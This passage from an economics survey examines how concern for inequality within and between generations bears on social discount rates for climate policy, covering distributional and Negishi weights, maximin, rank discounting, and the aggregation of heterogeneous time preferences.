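Weights are hard to use in practice because they require data on exactly who is affected. Averages hide the poorest people, whose losses get the largest weights. If each person loses one unit, an economist who knew only that average consumption was 25 would give the loss a weight of 1, when the correct average of the two groups' weights is 3.3. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found the same problem between countries in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*. Weighted estimates can more than double when economists add up national losses instead of regional ones, depending on how income is distributed within regions.

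Weights also value only small changes correctly. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* makes this criticism of the growth term in the discount rate, because most decisions affecting later generations involve large changes in people's wealth. The criticism applies to weights for the same reason. If a drought cut a poor person's consumption from 10 to 5, the weight would capture only half of the loss in wellbeing. For losses of that size, the planner has to use the welfare function directly.

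### Climate policy as foreign aid

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, thought that the usual reasons for discounting did not apply to climate policy. In *Intergenerational Discounting* (1995), he argues that time preference concerns people who postpone their own consumption, whereas cutting emissions gives consumption to other people. He found the growth term equally strange, because it allows for beneficiaries who are richer than the people paying, and societies rarely set out to transfer consumption from the poor to the rich.

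In *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), Schelling expects developed countries to bear the costs for at least the first fifty years, and the benefits to go to countries that are now undeveloped. This transfer, which he calls a foreign aid programme, is therefore from richer people to poorer ones, even though it is also from earlier people to later ones.

This seems to support spending heavily on emission cuts, but he adds that the programme should have to compete with other kinds of aid, which could help people who are very poor now instead of their much better-off descendants. The two-group example shows how much this raises the required return. Suppose consumption in both groups grows at 2% a year, so that the poor group consumes 27.2 in year 50, still less than the rich group's 40 today. For each unit spent, an emission cut has to return only 0.46 units to the poor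 group's descendants if the rich group would otherwise have consumed the money, but 7.4 units if the money would otherwise have gone to the poor group today.

Both figures are correct, and they explain much of the disagreement over climate policy. The first corresponds to a discount rate of −1.5% and the second to a rate of 4%. A government that does not intend to increase its aid budget cannot use the second figure to reject emission cuts, because it will not put the money to the better use it has in mind.

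### Leaving equality to taxes and transfers

Economists in the other group go further with the argument that the money could be put to better use. Nordhaus sets his discount rate to match the return on capital, and Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, has long argued that governments should choose projects for their efficiency and redistribute through the tax system.

At a 5% return, close to the rate Nordhaus used against Stern, 100 invested today grows to 1,218 in year 50. Instead of building the sea wall, the rich group could put the money in a fund and give the poor group twenty times what the wall would save them. On this view, the planner who uses the weights has approved a very bad way of helping poor people. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue for the market rate on these grounds. But Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Posner and Weisbach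 accept that the total amount to invest may have to be decided on ethical grounds.

Kaplow's argument about taxes is easiest to see within a single year. Suppose a railway costs the poor group 100 and brings the rich group 120. With the weights above, the cost is 625 and the benefit 47, so the planner rejects it. But if the government builds the railway, taxes the rich group 110 and pays the money to the poor group, both groups end up 10 better off than they would be without the railway.

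A defender of weights can object that moving the 110 has a cost, because taxes discourage work. Kaplow replies that favouring the poor through the choice of projects discourages work too, because people who lose favourable treatment as they earn more have the same reason to earn less as they would under a tax. A government that uses weights therefore still bears that cost, and it also ends up with worse projects.

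Fleurbaey and Zuber reply to the argument about the fund that the planner can take account of other investments without a market rate, by treating the fund as another project and valuing it with the same welfare function. If all of the fund's 1,218 goes to the rich group, it is worth 48 with weights, compared with 375 for the wall. If it all goes to the poor group, it is worth about 7,600. The fund therefore does more good than the wall as long as a little over 4% of its proceeds reach the poor. This result strongly supports the economists who favour the market return, although it partly reflects how little this wall achieves. If the wall saved the poor group 500 instead of 60, about 41% of the fund's proceeds would have to reach them for the fund to do more good.

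It also matters whether the fund is a real alternative. If the rich group would have spent its 100 on holidays, there would be no fund to divide in year 50. Gollier (2012), in *The debate on discounting*, argues for using the market return to discount a green project that takes money from productive capital, and an ethical rate for one that people pay for by consuming less. He would set the ethical rate between 1% and 2% for benefits in the distant future.

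Market returns are better evidence for short projects than for long ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that when one person pays now and benefits a few years later, only that person's willingness to wait matters, and interest rates provide some information about it. Over a century, the payer and the beneficiary are different people, and interest rates provide little information about how a planner should compare them.

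### Negishi weights

Most climate-economy models that divide the world into regions also use weights, but to prevent redistribution between regions. A planner who counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and assumes that extra consumption adds less wellbeing the richer someone is, will move consumption from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per person is equal. To prevent this, modellers multiply each region's wellbeing by a Negishi weight, which is inversely proportional to the wellbeing that an extra unit of consumption adds there.

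In the two-group example, an extra unit is worth 1/100 to a poor person and 1/1,600 to a rich one. Negishi weights therefore count the rich person's wellbeing 16 times as much as the poor person's. After weighting, a unit is worth the same in either group, so the planner has no reason to move it. Distributional weights, by contrast, multiply money rather than wellbeing, so that a loss counts for more when it falls on the poor.

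The method comes from a theorem Takashi Negishi proved in 1960. He showed that maximising a weighted sum of people's wellbeing gives the outcome of a competitive market, if the weights keep everyone within their budget. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives two further reasons why Nordhaus and Zili Yang adopted the weights in 1996. They considered large transfers between regions unrealistic, and they wanted the same carbon price everywhere so that the world would cut emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

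Nordhaus does not present the result as an ideal. He writes, in a passage that Lang quotes, that the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable. Critics reply that people use the results as advice anyway. Stanton (2010) points out that these models assume a dollar means more to the poor than to the rich. As Lang summarises the objection, they then apply this assumption between dates but suppress it between regions. A planner in such a model discounts the future because later people will be richer, yet has no reason to prefer helping Africa to helping the United States.

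Negishi weights can also change the discount rate, even though they are meant to keep distribution out of the calculation. Suppose the two groups converge fully by year 50. If the weights stay at 1 to 16, the planner will by then want to transfer consumption from the formerly poor group to the group that was always rich. Nordhaus and Yang avoid this by resetting the weights in every period, so that they reach 1 to 1 when the groups are equal. But a weight that changes over time acts as a discount rate. Each group's own growth would justify discounting the poor group's consumption at 7.7% a year and the rich group's at 2.1%. The reset weights replace both with a common rate, based on an average of the groups' discount factors. If that average is weighted by the groups' present shares of consumption, the common rate is 2.5%.

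The model therefore treats the poor group as far more patient than it is. Lang cites work by Emmerling and others showing that the weights in RICE distort regions' time preferences and saving in this way, while fixed weights do not. Because the distortion comes from differences in growth, it is largest when poor regions are catching up. In the example, convergence raises the equal-shares rate from 4% to 6.4%, while the Negishi planner's rate falls to 2.5%.

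### What happens when nobody makes the transfers

The case for ignoring distribution in the discount rate depends on somebody dealing with it by other means. Within one country this is at least possible, since a government that builds a railway can adjust taxes and benefits in the same budget. There is no world government to do the same for climate policy. Transfers between generations face a further difficulty. As Tol mentions in passing, a generation that sets money aside for particular people in the distant future cannot make later governments pass it on.

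Lang argues that efficiency and equality are not separate questions for climate policy. How much people will pay to prevent warming depends on their income, so the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on how income is distributed. This counts against the reply that the two questions remain separate even if politicians neglect one of them. The Negishi solution is efficient only if no transfers take place, and in that case it fails to maximise total wellbeing, so it is hard to find a situation in which a planner who cares about everyone equally should adopt it.

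Lang's alternative is to give everyone equal weight and impose the lack of transfers as a separate constraint. To measure the difference, Lang ran a version of RICE in three ways, all with η = 1.5 and no transfers between the twelve regions. The first used Negishi weights. The other two gave everyone equal weight, but one required a single world carbon price and the other let prices differ. The table shows the best price for 2025, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, at Nordhaus's and Stern's preferred rates of pure time preference.

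| | δ = 1.5% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 100 |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 121 |
| Equal weights, separate prices: United States | 338 | over 410 |
| European Union | 199 | over 638 |
| China | 32 | 134 |
| India | 10 | 41 |
| Africa | 5 | 23 |

With a single world price, equal weights raise the price by only 15% when δ is 1.5%, while lowering δ to 0.1% quadruples it. Equal weights have a larger effect when regions have separate prices. Rich regions then cut emissions much faster and the poorest are allowed to emit more, leaving total emissions 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Warming peaks at 2.6°C instead of 3.0°C. The cuts cost more money than they would under a single price but reduce wellbeing less, because richer people pay for more of them.

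The increase in the single price comes almost entirely from Africa. Africa's Negishi weight in 2025 is about one-seventieth that of the United States, yet it suffers the largest damage relative to its income and has the fastest population growth. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weights calculation, or gave it the same temperature damage as the United States, peak warming returned to 3.0°C. The result therefore depends on how well the model represents damage in Africa.

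Equal weights raise a single world carbon price only if the poor region's share of the benefits from a higher price is larger than its share of the costs, so in principle they could lower it. The effect is also smaller if the poor region's income catches up with the rich region's. In a simple two-region calculation, Lang assumes that the poor region suffers twice the damage relative to its income and that its population grows at 2% a year. Equal weights then raise the carbon price by 44% if income per head grows at 2% in both regions, but by only 18% if it grows at 4% in the poor region.

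None of this shows that governments should adopt weights as large as those in the examples. A planner who valued a unit for the poor at sixteen times a unit for the rich would do more than price carbon. Without political limits, Lang's equal-weights planner would transfer income until all regions consumed the same amount per head. Governments do not do this, so either they are failing by their own standards or they care less about distant inequality than the weights imply. Economists who prefer transfers can fairly ask, as Schelling's comparison with aid does, why a concern for the poor that is too weak to support an aid budget should be strong enough to set the price of carbon. But this argument is about the size of the weights, and it does not support weights of 1 to 16 in favour of the rich.

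### British and American guidance

Official guidance mostly keeps equality out of the discount rate. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, sets a rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years and lower rates after that. The rate is based on an η of 1. Officials may separately weight costs and benefits by income, using an η of 1.3. At that value, a unit for the poor group in the example counts about six times as much as a unit for the rich group. The manual therefore applies more aversion to inequality among people alive today than between generations.

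The United States went further in 2023, when the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on analyzing regulations. The revision set a discount rate of 2%, based on the yield of government bonds and without regard to equality. As Lang notes, it also allowed agencies to use distributional weights. The η it suggested for these weights, 1.4, did not depend on bond yields and would give the poor group about seven times the weight of the rich.

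In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke its 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and restore the 2003 version, which has no distributional weights. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, and use the same discount rates, 3% and 7%, for everyone.

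## The case for making equality a goal of the plan itself

A planner who adjusts the discount rate or weights gains and losses is still adding up discounted wellbeing, and a sum can justify almost any inequality if enough people gain from it. Some philosophers and economists would give equality a firmer place in the plan, either as the thing to maximise or as a limit on what the plan may do. The planner then derives the discount rate from the plan instead of choosing it beforehand.

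### Rawls and the problem of saving

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. Economists usually turn this "difference principle" into maximin, the rule that ranks plans by how well the worst-off person or generation fares.

Maximin can keep a poor society poor when it also covers people who live at different times. In a growing economy the first generation is the worst off, and saving makes it poorer. Later generations may gain far more than the first one loses, but they cannot compensate it, so a maximin planner forbids net saving. Robert Solow showed this in 1974 for an economy that also uses up an exhaustible resource. Consumption stays constant forever, at a level that depends on the society's initial capital. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow had tried a version in which each generation also cares about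 its children, as Rawls had assumed. Consumption then either stayed constant or rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern, so there was still no steady growth.

Rawls wanted neither this result nor the utilitarian one. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, quote his worry that utilitarianism may demand "heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for later ones that are far better off. James Mirrlees had calculated that a planner with δ = 0 might ask people to save up to half their net income. Discounting later wellbeing would reduce the sacrifice, but Rawls thought this unequal treatment of generations had "no intrinsic ethical appeal".

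Rawls's solution was a separate principle of just savings. Each generation should save at a rate it would want earlier generations to have followed. Once the society can support just institutions, net saving may stop. The difference principle then applies within each generation to what remains after saving. This avoids the conflict, but he gave no formula for the rate, so an economist calculating a plan has to supply one.

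### Two countries and a maximin planner

In *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, Vincent Martinet, Stellio Del Campo and Robert Cairns keep maximin between generations, despite its problem with saving, and study a case where each generation contains a rich country and a poor one. The planner looks for the highest level of welfare that every generation can have.

The two countries have equal populations and the same technology, which does not improve over time, but the rich country starts with more capital. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, and output can never exceed a fixed ceiling. Nobody can move capital or consumption between the countries, so each divides its own output between consumption and investment.

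Suppose a country with capital X produces 100 × X / (X + 1,000) a year. A poor country with 111 units of capital then produces 10, and a rich one with 667 units produces 40. These amounts match the consumption of the two groups in the earlier example. An extra unit of capital earns 8.1% a year in the poor country and 3.6% in the rich one.

If the planner wants each country to keep its own consumption constant, both countries consume everything they produce. Generations are then equal, but one country always consumes 10 and the other 40.

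If the planner instead counts only each generation's total consumption, it invests all of the poor country's output, because capital earns more there, and lets the rich country live partly off its capital. In the example, the poor country consumes nothing for about fifteen years while the rich country consumes 54.5. When their capital stocks meet, both consume 27.2 from then on. The total is the same in every year and 9% higher than the 50 they could have consumed by keeping their capital stocks constant. Setting a minimum for the poor country's consumption does not change this pattern, because the planner holds that country's consumption at the minimum.

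This is unfair to the poor country's first generation, but the objective is not unusual. Manski observes that macroeconomists commonly use discounted world product as a stand-in for welfare. That measure also ignores who consumes what within a generation.

Martinet and colleagues then replace total consumption with the equally distributed equivalent. The planner now has an inequality aversion η that applies only within generations. For each unit of capital that the rich country uses up, the poor country adds

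(poor country's consumption / rich country's consumption)^η

units. With η = 0 the exchange is one for one. With η = 2 the planner is reluctant to hold down the poor country's consumption, so it invests very little, and at the start the rich country in the example uses up about thirty units of capital for every unit the poor country gains.

| Planner's aversion to inequality within a generation | Consumption at first (poor, rich) | Consumption in the long run (poor, rich) |
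|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 0 and 54.5 | 27.2 and 27.2 |
| η = 2 | 9.6 and 53 | 16.2 and 16.2 |
| Infinite | 10 and 40 | 10 and 40 |

With η = 2, the poor country's consumption rises throughout and the rich country's falls. Their combined consumption drops from about 62 to 32, although every generation is equally well off by the planner's measure. Martinet and colleagues call this pattern "differentiated degrowth". The total falls as the gap narrows because a less equal generation needs more consumption to reach the same equally distributed equivalent.

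They suggest that such a path may suit a world in which poor countries need growth but the environment may need less of it overall. The example makes the path look less attractive. If the two countries stood still, they would already have an equally distributed equivalent of 16 a head. The plan raises this only to 16.2, by letting the first generations in the rich country run down capital that could have kept total consumption at 50.

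A planner with infinite aversion to inequality cares only about the worse-off country. No extra consumption in the rich country can justify asking the poor one to save, so the poor country never grows. This rule, called maximin, would by itself allow the rich country to waste its surplus, so the table assumes that the planner also wants the rich country to do as well as it can without harming the poor one.

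### Which results depend on which assumptions

Total consumption falls whenever the equally distributed equivalent stays constant and the gap between the countries narrows. The claim that the gap narrows depends on the countries having the same technology. If transfers are impossible and the planner's aversion to inequality is finite, the planner builds up capital where an extra unit earns more and runs it down where it earns less, usually until the two returns are equal. Equal returns mean equal capital and consumption when the technology is the same, but if the technologies differ, either country may end up ahead.

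The growing country may be the rich one. If capital earns a higher return there despite its larger stock, the plan widens the gap, and a planner with no aversion to inequality may run the poor country's capital down to zero. Aversion to inequality then has the opposite long-run effect, because it holds back consumption in the rich country, which therefore invests more and leaves later generations with more in total.

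The ban on transfers matters even more. If the planner in the example could share consumption freely, both countries could consume 27.2 from the first day while the poor country still invested all its output. If capital could move instantly and at no cost, each country would have 389 units and could consume 28 forever. A long-run level of 16.2 is much worse than either. In this model, most of the conflict between equality within and between generations comes from the lack of transfers, and Martinet and colleagues accept that transfers would solve the problem.

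They also consider foreign investment that earns the going return in the poor country. The planner sends capital there and later withdraws it, both as fast as possible, so that each country ends up owning the same amount of capital. At its peak, this investment exceeds what private investors would choose, because it continues after capital has begun to earn less in the poor country than in the rich one.

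The plan also implies a discount rate for each country, which is the rate at which the planner's value for a unit of consumption falls each year. This equals the return on an extra unit of capital there. With η = 2, the rates in the example start at 8.1% in the poor country and 3.6% in the rich one, and both approach 7.0%. So as the countries become more equal, the poor country's rate falls and the rich country's rises, although the planner never set either.

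These rates are high. Consumption is constant in the long run, so the Ramsey rule gives 7.0% only if δ is 7.0%. A planner who insists that all generations be equally well off therefore rejects the same small projects as one who discounts later wellbeing by 7% a year. The plan protects later generations by guaranteeing them a level of welfare, and once that level is secure, the planner has no reason to invest more for them.

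### Discounting only when the future is better off

Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra proposed a less rigid rule in 2010. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, the planner discounts later wellbeing in the ordinary way as long as the future is at least as well off as the present. If the present is better off, it gets no weight at all. Write W(t) for welfare from date t onwards and b for a discount factor between 0 and 1:

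W(t) = (1 − b) × u(c(t)) + b × W(t+1) if u(c(t)) is no higher than W(t+1)

W(t) = W(t+1) if u(c(t)) is higher

Suppose b is 0.74 per generation, which corresponds to a δ of about 1% a year over thirty years. The present generation has a wellbeing of 10, all later ones will have 8, and a policy would lower the present generation's wellbeing by 1 and raise each later generation's by 0.1. An ordinary discounting planner compares a loss of 0.26 × 1 with a gain of 0.74 × 0.1 and rejects the policy. Asheim and Mitra's planner accepts it, ignoring the loss because the present generation is better off. If the present generation had a wellbeing of 6, both planners would reject the policy.

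Dietz and Asheim (2012) defend this asymmetry in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*. When later people will be richer, a sacrifice for their benefit may raise total wellbeing but makes the generations less equal, so it is reasonable to weigh the gain in wellbeing against the loss of equality. When they will be poorer, a sacrifice that makes all of them better off increases the undiscounted total and also reduces inequality.

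But giving the present no weight goes further than that argument supports. In the example, the planner would also cut present wellbeing from 10 to 8.1 to raise later wellbeing from 8 to 8.001. Dietz and Asheim acknowledge that losing sensitivity to the present is a drawback of the rule.

The rule allows poor societies to grow. In a simple growth model, as long as capital earns more than δ, the rule gives the same rising consumption path as ordinary discounting. If capital earns less than δ, a planner who discounts in the ordinary way would run it down and leave later generations poorer, whereas Asheim and Mitra's planner keeps consumption constant.

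For climate policy, the two rules can differ only if damage is severe enough to make consumption fall at some point. In Nordhaus's DICE model, without climate damage, consumption per person rises from $6,667 in 2005 to about $26,000 in 2105. Dietz and Asheim ran the model with randomly drawn values for eight uncertain quantities, including how strongly the planet warms and how fast damage grows at high temperatures. The chance of falling consumption was very small, even without emission cuts. But because of that chance, strict limits on carbon dioxide raised welfare under the sustainable rule, even with a fairly high δ, while the same limits lowered welfare under ordinary discounting. Because DICE treats the world as one average person, the result concerns only equality between generations.

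Uncertainty also makes the rule time-inconsistent. Dietz and Asheim compare a safe policy, which gives every period a wellbeing of 1, with a gamble that gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, and then either 5 or 0 forever with equal chances. With b = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.75 in period 0, so the planner chooses the safe policy. By period 2 it is worth 1.5, so the planner prefers the gamble. If the bad outcome occurs, the periods before it are better off than the future and get no weight. Fewer of those periods remain as time passes, which raises the gamble's value.

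### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim's alternative keeps discounting but detaches it from the calendar. Their planner lists the generations from worst off to best off and gives each one b times the weight of the one below it:

W = (1 − b) × sum over ranks r = 1, 2, 3, … of b^(r−1) × u(consumption at rank r)

The rule gives the most weight to the poorest generation and less to each richer one, regardless of when they live. If each generation is richer than the last, the order from poorest to richest is also the order in time, so the rule is the same as ordinary discounting. Discounting then expresses concern for the poorest generation, which happens to live first.

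The discount rate between the first generation and a later one is approximately

r = δ × (change in rank / generations elapsed) + η × g

where δ is now a rate per rank and g is growth per generation. Suppose three generations consume 25, 40 and 20, with η = 2 and δ = 0.3, which again corresponds to about 1% a year. The third generation is the worst off and the first is next. A unit for the third is therefore worth 2.1 times as much as a unit for the first, whereas ordinary discounting with the same numbers would give 0.86. With any positive δ, the rate is negative whenever the later generation is poorer.

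The rank rule removes a conflict in ordinary discounting, where an egalitarian has reason to lower δ, out of fairness to later people, but also to raise η, which increases the discount rate in a growing economy. Under the rank rule, both parameters measure aversion to inequality, and a planner with a higher value of either discounts more if later generations will be richer and less if they will be poorer. Zuber and Asheim conclude that such a planner would agree with Nordhaus's gradual emission cuts if people will be better off despite climate change, and would demand strong action if they will not. The dispute over climate policy remains unsettled, but under this rule the answer depends on a forecast of whether later people will be better off instead of on whether the planner values them less.

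The weights can shift as generations pass. In the example, the third generation ranks two places below the second, because the first lies between them, so it gets 1.8 times the second's weight before η is applied. Once the first generation is dead, the second and third are only one place apart for a planner who ranks just the remaining generations, and the ratio falls to 1.35. A plan that requires the second generation to save for the third may therefore no longer look best when the time comes. Zuber and Asheim accept this weakness but find that it causes no problem in the two standard growth models they study. In those models, a more inequality-averse society stops growing sooner and ends up more equal but with lower consumption.

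### Separating time from inequality

Ordinary discounting allows few forms of aversion to inequality. Nesje and Piacquadio call the much larger family of rules that separate attitudes to time from attitudes to inequality "modular".

They convert calendar time into what they call equivalent time, which runs from 0 to 1 and in which equal stretches count equally. With a constant δ of 1% a year, the first 69 years take up half of equivalent time, the next 69 a quarter, and so on. In *Economists*, a University of Copenhagen news article about the work, Nesje says discounting works "as if future people live shorter lives".

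After the conversion, the planner can give each stretch equal weight, as if it were a person, and apply any ordinary inequality measure to the stretches, such as the Atkinson index or the Gini coefficient. For rules that depend only on relative consumption, welfare is then average consumption multiplied by one minus inequality, with both measured in equivalent time.

Nesje and Piacquadio prove that this separation works under one main condition, provided that more consumption at any time counts as an improvement. The planner must be able to divide every period into two parts that matter equally, so that swapping the consumption levels of the two parts makes the plan no better or worse, whatever happens at other times. At a δ of 1%, for example, the first 38 years of the next century matter as much as the last 62.

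One family of modular rules gives the discount rate

ρ + η × g_c + γ × g_r

Here ρ is pure time preference, written δ elsewhere, and g_c is consumption growth. By analogy with Zuber and Asheim's formula, g_r is the rate at which a generation's rank rises, and γ is how much the planner cares about rank. When γ = 0, the formula is the Ramsey rule. When ρ = 0, the planner no longer discounts for time alone, and the rate has the same form as Zuber and Asheim's. A planner who wants more equality between generations can raise γ without changing ρ.

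However, the framework describes each generation by a single level of consumption, so γ cannot represent concern for today's poor. The framework also does not specify where the planner's attitudes should come from. Nesje hopes it will help governments reflect values that people actually hold. Manski points out that economists could in principle ask people now alive about their preferences for equity between generations, but do not routinely do so.

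Piacquadio has also studied a dilemma about which generations to compare, because equality between neighbouring generations is a different goal from equality between distant ones. If each generation may consume 10% more than the one before, neighbours are always nearly equal, yet the twentieth generation after the first consumes almost seven times as much as the first. If the planner limits that generation to twice the first's consumption, growth has to stay below 3.6% a generation, and an economy with productive investments has to leave many of them unused.

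### Stagnation, numbers and progress

The standard objection to maximin between generations is that it keeps a poor society poor. Martinet and colleagues reply that this is less serious when each generation contains a rich and a poor country, because the poor country then grows unless the planner's aversion to inequality is infinite. They are right, but this growth requires a rich country whose capital the planner can run down. If every country were equally poor, the plan would keep them all at that level.

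The growth is also modest. A planner who maximised discounted wellbeing with δ = 1% would keep investing in both countries until an extra unit of capital earned only 1%. In the example, each country would then consume 68, compared with 16.2 under maximin with η = 2. Under discounting, η affects the path to this level of consumption but not the level itself. Rawls's savings principle and Asheim and Mitra's rule are better replies to the stagnation objection, because both let a poor society save.

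Another objection is that maximin ignores how many generations gain. It rules out a small loss to the worst-off generation even if a thousand later generations would each gain enormously. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, describe giving all the weight to one worst-off person as a "tyranny of non-aggregation".

Martinet and colleagues answer with a theorem by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden. Under the theorem, a planner must adopt maximin if they believe both that tiny gains for better-off people can't justify a large sacrifice by the worst off, however many people gain, and that duplicating the whole population should not change which distribution is better. Anyone who finds maximin too extreme must therefore reject at least one of these beliefs.

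Rank discounting does the latter. With b = 0.74, all the generations better off than the worst-off one together have less than three times its weight, however many there are. If the worst-off generation gives up 2 units of wellbeing, the plan is worthwhile once five later generations gain 1 each, provided the ranking stays the same. If it gives up 3, no number of such gains is enough. This seems a sensible compromise for generations.

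The rule works less well when it ranks individuals, as it must if the planner cares about equality within generations. Martinet and colleagues mention this extension as a way to treat the two kinds of equality together. On the path where both groups keep their shares, the order would be today's poor at 10, the poor of year 50 at 27.2, today's rich at 40 and the rich of year 50 at 108.7, so the future poor would come before the present rich. But if b stayed at 0.74 for each person, the ten worst-off people in the world would have 95% of the total weight, and the rule would be almost the same as maximin. The planner would have to bring b very close to 1, and how close would depend on the number of people.

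*Egalitarianism across generations* raises a philosophical objection to valuing equality over time for its own sake. It argues that objecting to unequal distributions as such leads to counterintuitive judgements about different generations. Most people are glad, for example, when children live better than their grandparents did, although this is an inequality. The paper also argues that egalitarians cannot avoid such judgements by discounting or excluding inequalities between generations. It would instead base the case against inequality on how people stand in relation to one another and on the harm that inequality does.

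Maximin partly escapes this objection because it depends on how well off the worst off are, not on the gap between them and others, and it allows progress that requires no sacrifice from the worst-off generation. But most progress requires somebody to save first. Concern about relations between people also applies more naturally to rich and poor people who share a society than to people who live centuries apart. A planner persuaded by the objection would have a reason to make equality within each generation a goal of the plan, but no similar reason to keep consumption equal across generations.

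## The case for resetting the rate as groups become more equal

The planners described so far give every group the same δ, but people differ widely in how much they prefer wellbeing now to wellbeing later. One study that Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) cite in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* found individual rates between 0 and 70% a year. A planner who wants to respect these preferences has to combine them into one δ, and the result depends on how much each group counts. Equalisation changes how much each group counts, so it can change δ. On this basis, Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi argue that a planner should revise the rate once the groups are in balance.

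### How a society's patience drifts

Gollier and Zeckhauser study a society that has a known amount to consume at each date and divides it efficiently, so that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Impatient people take more in the early years and accept less later on. The society as a whole then discounts wellbeing at an average of its members' rates:

society's δ = sum of (δᵢ × Tᵢ) / sum of Tᵢ

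Tᵢ is a person's tolerance for fluctuations in consumption, −u′(c) / u″(c). More tolerant people have more influence on the rate because they adjust more when society moves consumption from one date to another. Someone who insists on the same consumption every year does not adjust, so they have no influence on the rate, however patient they are.

With the usual wellbeing function, tolerance is c/η, so the weights are shares of consumption only if everyone has the same η. If two people have equal consumption, but one has a δ of 5% and an η of 1 and the other has a δ of 20% and an η of 10, the second person has a tenth of the first one's weight. The average δ is then 6.4%, instead of the 12.5% that weighting by consumption would give.

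The average also changes over time, even when each person's own rate is constant. Suppose a poor group has a δ of 3% and a rich group 1%. Both have logarithmic wellbeing (η = 1), and the planner weights the poor group's wellbeing at 0.3 and the rich group's at 0.7. At date t, the poor and rich groups' shares of consumption are in the ratio 0.3 × e^(−0.03t) to 0.7 × e^(−0.01t).

| Year | Poor group's share of consumption | Forward rate of δ | Average rate of δ from today |
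|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.60% | 1.60% |
| 50 | 14% | 1.27% | 1.42% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.11% | 1.30% |
| 200 | 1% | 1.02% | 1.17% |

The rate moves towards that of the more patient group because that group consumes a growing share of the total. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the rate falls in this way whenever people's tolerance of fluctuations in consumption increases with how much they consume, as economists usually assume. In one of their examples, individual rates average 5% across the population. The society's rate starts at 7.5%, because impatient people consume most at first, then falls to 5% in year 20 and 2.1% in year 100. In another example, one person has a rate of 20% and the other 5%, and both are very tolerant of fluctuations. Nearly all of the drop in the society's rate from 20% to 5% happens within about five years, around year 9.

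Gollier and Zeckhauser read this as a reason to use low rates for distant benefits, but an egalitarian would find the reason for the fall in δ unattractive. In the table, δ falls only because the poor group's share of consumption shrinks from 30% to almost nothing. If total consumption grew at 2% a year, the poor group's consumption would rise by 43% in total and then stop growing, while the rich group's kept rising. The poor group accepts this because it values early consumption so highly. The result also requires the society to move consumption freely between its members and to bind them to the plan at the start, since the poor group would have good reason to renegotiate in year 100 if it could.

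### A planner who favours the worst-off group

Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi add a concern for equality. Their planner faces several lobby groups, whose influence depends on their wealth, and maximises

W = (1 − θ) × sum of (yᵢ × Uᵢ) + θ × (the lowest Uᵢ)

Uᵢ is group i's wellbeing, discounted at the group's own rate, and yᵢ is its share of wealth. θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the planner cares about the worst-off group. If θ = 0, the planner counts each group's wellbeing in proportion to its wealth, which resembles using Negishi weights. If θ = 1, the planner follows maximin. The planner divides a fixed total of consumption among the groups to maximize W, then averages their rates, weighted by their consumption. The result is a value of δ, to which the planner must still add η × g to get a discount rate for consumption.

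Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi argue that concern for equality lowers the discount rate. They add that a lower rate may at first displease the groups that consume more, and perhaps also the deprived groups it is meant to help, so the planner could lose these groups' votes. They also warn against supporting one group for too long, since this would open a new gap between that group and the rest. They therefore argue that the planner's rate should be "dynamically changed after correcting inequality and creating balance between groups". Otherwise, they expect inequality to return and the rate to rise sharply.

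### Testing the model with two groups

The simplest test uses logarithmic wellbeing at t = 0, before any discounting. The poor group has 0.3 of the wealth and the rich group has 0.7. As long as the poor group is worse off, its total weight is (1 − θ) × 0.3 + θ and the rich group's is (1 − θ) × 0.7. Because wellbeing is logarithmic and the weights add up to 1, each group's share of consumption equals its weight.

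The poor group gets 44% of consumption when θ = 0.2 and half when θ = 0.286. Higher values of θ change nothing, because if the poor group had more than half, the rich group would be worse off and the planner would move consumption back.

| θ | Poor group's share of consumption | Planner's δ if the poor have 3% and the rich 1% | Planner's δ if the poor have 1% and the rich 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
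| 0.2 | 44% | 1.88% | 2.12% |
| 0.286 or more | 50% | 2% | 2% |

The claim that concern for equality lowers the rate is true only if the poor are more patient than the rich. If they are less patient, concern for equality raises it. Yet Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi assume the poor are less patient when they derive their solution, since they number the groups from poorest to richest and from most to least impatient. Their assumptions therefore imply that concern for equality should raise the rate.

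The change is small in either direction. Complete equality moves δ by 0.4 percentage points, whereas full convergence in the earlier example raised the equal-shares rate by 2.4 points with no change in δ.

People's patience may also depend on how rich they are. Gollier and Zeckhauser note that richer economies often seem more patient, though wealth could cause patience or patience could cause wealth. If the poor group's δ fell from 3% to 1% as its consumption caught up, the planner's rate would end at 1% instead of 2%. Equality would then come with a lower rate because the poor had become more patient, not because the planner gave them more weight. The model cannot represent this because each group's δ is fixed.

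### Faults in the published solution

Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi base their claim about a lower rate on an example with three groups, which have wealth shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. Their formula always gives the extra weight θ to group 1, which is the poorest group in their derivation but the richest and most patient in the example.

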